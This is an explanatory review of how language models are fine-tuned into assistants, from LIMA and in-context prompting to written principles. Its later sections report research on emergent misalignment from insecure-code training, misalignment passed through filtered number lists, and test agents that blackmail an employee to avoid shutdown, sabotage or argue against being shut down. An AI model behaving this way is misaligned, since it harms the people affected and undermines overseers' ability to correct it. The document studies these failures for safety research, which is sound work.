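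A base model, which has only learned to continue ordinary text, is an unreliable chat assistant. It may follow a question with similar questions instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further, using sample answers, people's ratings of its answers, written principles, or a mixture of these.

### A thousand sample answers

By 2023, some developers were fine-tuning models on millions of sample answers and then training them on human feedback. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's base model LLaMA on 1,000 sample answers and used no human feedback.

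The researchers took 750 of the examples from websites, mainly Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums and wikiHow's how-to articles. They wrote another 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They made the questions as varied as possible but kept all the answers in the style of a helpful assistant, so they left out forum answers written in the first person.

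In the main test, LIMA and other models answered 300 new prompts, and paid workers compared the answers. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58% and text-davinci-003's in 65%. LIMA also did better than a model fine-tuned from the same base on 52,000 examples. All these models date from early 2023.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from its training on general text. On this view, sample answers only teach the model which style and format to use with people.

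LIMA's 1,000 training examples conveyed some behaviors better than others. None was a conversation with several turns, and adding 30 such conversations greatly improved LIMA's dialogue. Only 13 examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a harmful request. LIMA answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to answer unsafely when that intent was implicit. The 13 refusals were apparently enough to show that the assistant should refuse some requests, but not enough to show which ones.

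### Facts can't be inferred from other facts

An earlier experiment supports part of this conclusion. In *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned T5, a Google language model, on 32 to 2,048 examples of different tasks. The table shows scores out of 100 for a version with 800 million parameters. GPT-3, which is over 200 times larger, had at most 64 examples in its prompt.

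| Task | T5, 32 examples | T5, 2,048 examples | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 65.0 | 85.4 | 77.5 |
| SQuAD 2 (finding an answer in a passage) | 39.4 | 78.9 | 69.8 |
| Natural Questions (no passage) | 5.1 | 6.3 | 29.9 |
| TriviaQA (no passage) | 12.0 | 10.7 | 71.2 |

More examples helped a lot when the answer was in the passage or the model only had to choose yes or no, but they hardly helped when the model had to recall the answer. Kirstain and colleagues illustrate this with Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, which a model can't work out from examples about other capitals. If the question lists four cities, though, the model can learn to rule out Rome and Tokyo. When the researchers took the answer options out of multiple-choice questions, most of the benefit of extra examples disappeared.

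These results fit the claim that models learn little knowledge from examples, but they also show that models learn more than style from them. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared models fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of one task. The models trained on the task did far better at it.

However, when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to school maths problems, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's more often, although many of them were wrong. A judge can therefore favour an answer for its manner even when its content is worse. People judged LIMA's main test and may have been less swayed by manner, but that test also measured preferences.

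### Sample answers in the prompt

Lin and colleagues (2024) went further and did not change the model's weights. They gave base models a prompt called URIAL, which contains three sample answers and a list of rules about being helpful, honest and harmless. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades the answers to a question and a follow-up from 1 to 10.

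| Model | First answer | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base model with URIAL | 6.95 | 5.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's chat version | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 base model with URIAL | 7.96 | 5.04 |
| GPT-4, chat version | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL's three examples each contain only one question and answer, which probably explains the low follow-up scores in the last column. When Zhao and colleagues added a second turn to each example, Llama's follow-up score rose to 6.44.

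More examples in the prompt improved first answers, but the gains stopped after 10 to 30 examples. For Mistral-7B, one of the two models, fine-tuning on the same examples was about as good as prompting up to 50 examples, and then kept improving. For Llama, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to catch up. Fine-tuned models were also clearly better at follow-up questions, although their training examples didn't contain any.

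URIAL's examples explain only part of its success. With suitable settings for choosing each word, the Mistral base model scored 6.52 on MT-Bench with no examples and 6.99 with three. The written rules made no significant difference. That result is only weak evidence against written principles, because MT-Bench mostly measures how well a model follows ordinary instructions, and Zhao and colleagues didn't study safety.

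Matching answers to their questions mattered more here than correct labels did in Min and colleagues' tests with random labels. Llama scored 7.81 with six examples in the prompt, but 2.13 when Zhao and colleagues paired each answer with the wrong question. A model that can already sort reviews can ignore a wrong label, but six irrelevant replies all indicate that the next reply should be irrelevant too.

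### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Examples can also teach a model behavior that their writers didn't intend. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026, first released in February 2025), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw, with no comment or warning.

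The model learned the task, writing insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tests. But it also gave bad answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, including claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and harmful advice. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were of this kind, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call the effect *emergent misalignment*. They distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation because the bad behaviour is scattered and doesn't seem to serve any goal.

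The percentages depend on the questions, so they don't show how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. The comparisons between models are more informative:

- Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't become misaligned in this way.
- Neither did models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models, by contrast, usually still refused such requests.
- In the most revealing control, the code was the same but the user asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. This didn't produce similar misbehaviour either.

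The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model picks up on the intent behind the answers. Someone who adds flaws to a stranger's program without saying so is probably malicious, while someone who writes them for a security class is helping. The original 6,000 examples fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user", and nothing in them favours the narrower rule.

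The classroom version didn't remove the problem completely. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on it wrote insecure code about as often as the other models. They also gave misaligned answers to other questions a small fraction of the time when a prompt mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class.

The examples don't have to look harmful. Betley and colleagues got the same effect with lists of numbers that a model told to be evil had produced, often including numbers such as 666. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a stricter version, in which a misaligned model produced the numbers and a filter removed those with bad associations. Training on the remaining numbers could still make another model misaligned, though a person reading them would have seen nothing wrong.

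Adding examples of good conduct afterwards can leave some misalignment in place. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested this remedy with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The resulting model could pass the standard tests, but still gave some misaligned answers when the prompt set it up as a coding assistant. The good examples had come from ordinary conversations, so the rule "behave well, except when coding" was consistent with both rounds of training.

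Researchers still disagree about why the models generalise so broadly. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), some think fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character the model had already learned, others point to the intent that the data implies, and others to the training process. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites Soligo and colleagues' finding that the broad change is the easier solution for the model to learn. It also cites Minder and colleagues, who object that training on narrow data alone is unrealistic and recommend mixing in harmless examples.

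### Putting the principles in writing

Written principles can state the intent that a model would otherwise have to infer from sample answers. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, December 2024) describes OpenAI's method for training a model on such principles. The model first answers prompts that include the relevant safety rules, reasoning about how they apply. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. In a further stage of training, another model scores its answers against the rules. This method still uses examples, but they include the reasons for each answer.

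*Claude's Constitution* describes in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its assistant, Claude. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on what Claude should be like. One of its principles is that Claude shouldn't undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it. That principle covers many situations for which nobody has written a sample answer.

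### Good conduct with and without reasons

Anthropic needed something of this kind after its Claude 4 models did badly in tests that put an AI agent in an ethical dilemma. In one test, the agent reads a company's emails and learns that the employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail him. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct had consisted of ordinary chats, without the tools an agent uses. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the model therefore fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about AI.

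They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

| Examples used in fine-tuning | Amount of text, in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI in a similar dilemma behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
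| A user in a dilemma gets thoughtful advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues got the answers with reasoning by giving the model that wrote them an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents. They removed the instruction before training. Both sets of examples showed the same choice to behave well, but the set with reasoning also included the reasons for it.

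The advice in the last row is the best evidence of generalisation, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it, whereas in the tests the assistant itself has to act. This small set also gave the best overall result on a broader automated test of conduct. Training on dilemmas that closely resemble the test can fix the test result without fixing much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have this training.

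Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories that narrate the thoughts of AI characters who behave well. The material contained no sample chats, and none of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but training on a large set of it reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

These are a company's results on its own models. The most important step in making the advice examples was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the advice itself as well as the reasoning behind it.

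de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran a cheaper test with a habit that is easy to measure. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on maths problems in which the final answer was in a box, then asked it about other subjects, such as gifts. After the examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its answers. After the same examples with the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box before each answer, it boxed 94.5%.

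But a sentence that only said the question came from a larger set of problems raised the figure to 62.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why. So at least part of the gain may not come from the reason. The "reason" also just stated the habit, and a model that has written that statement will tend to act on it.

The pattern was similar with richer traits. More explicit reasoning made a model show more concern for animals in new situations, without bringing animals into questions about programming. It also strengthened an undesirable trait, arguing against being shut down. Reasons seem to help both good and bad behaviour generalise.

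### Reading principles through examples

A critic can object that a model's interpretation of written principles also depends on examples. The model learns what "honest" covers from the many uses of the word in its training text. If later examples conflict with a principle, they may determine what the model does with it.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested the second part of this objection in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. They trained another copy on text about dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew. They then trained both copies on the same 8,192 examples, in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew gave the same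 answer.

When following the charter and taking the cheapest crew later led to different choices, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second took the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The examples were consistent with both rules, and the text determined which one each copy tended to follow.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that contradicted the text. The first copy followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. In conversation, the first copy still described the charter correctly and endorsed it about as much as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

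This isn't clearly a mistake by the learner. For the first copy, "choose the cheapest crew" fitted all 8,192 examples, while the charter fitted only 98% of them. To learn the charter, the model would have had to treat 164 consistent examples as errors, and it had no evidence that they were.

Rules that appeared only in the text had a weaker effect. In another experiment, every example followed the charter, but two of its seven clauses never affected the choice in any of them. On new voyages where those two clauses mattered, reading about the charter raised correct choices from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for a smaller model. The gains were smaller when the text described these clauses without showing anyone apply them. A text may also fail to convey a prohibition. Baines and colleagues cite work by Mayne and colleagues in which models learned poorly from documents containing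 negations.

Written principles can be combined with examples. Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching principles and showing good conduct worked best together, and Baines and colleagues agree that such texts help when the later examples are complete and consistent. Even the weaker result is a gain of 34 percentage points on rules that no fine-tuning example showed. Words do get their meaning from examples, but a model has already learned what most words mean from general text, so a developer who writes "don't deceive the user" doesn't have to supply those examples again.

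It is less clear how long the text's effect lasts. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, it survived reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues report that Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that such effects tended to disappear when models were trained to reason. In Baines and colleagues' own test with a Gemma 4 model, text about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same kind of task. What the training rewarded may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's training rewarded harmless conduct, in line with the constitution, while the ambiguous voyages gave no reason to prefer the charter to the lowest price.

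Later training can weaken behavior learned from sample answers, even when the new training is unrelated. De la Fuente and Conmy studied a model trained on sample answers based on a written philosophy, which made it less likely to harm people to protect itself. Further fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated examples could erase this effect while leaving the model's abilities intact. The effect lasted better if the model had first been trained on documents about the philosophy, or if its own ordinary answers had been part of the training from the start.
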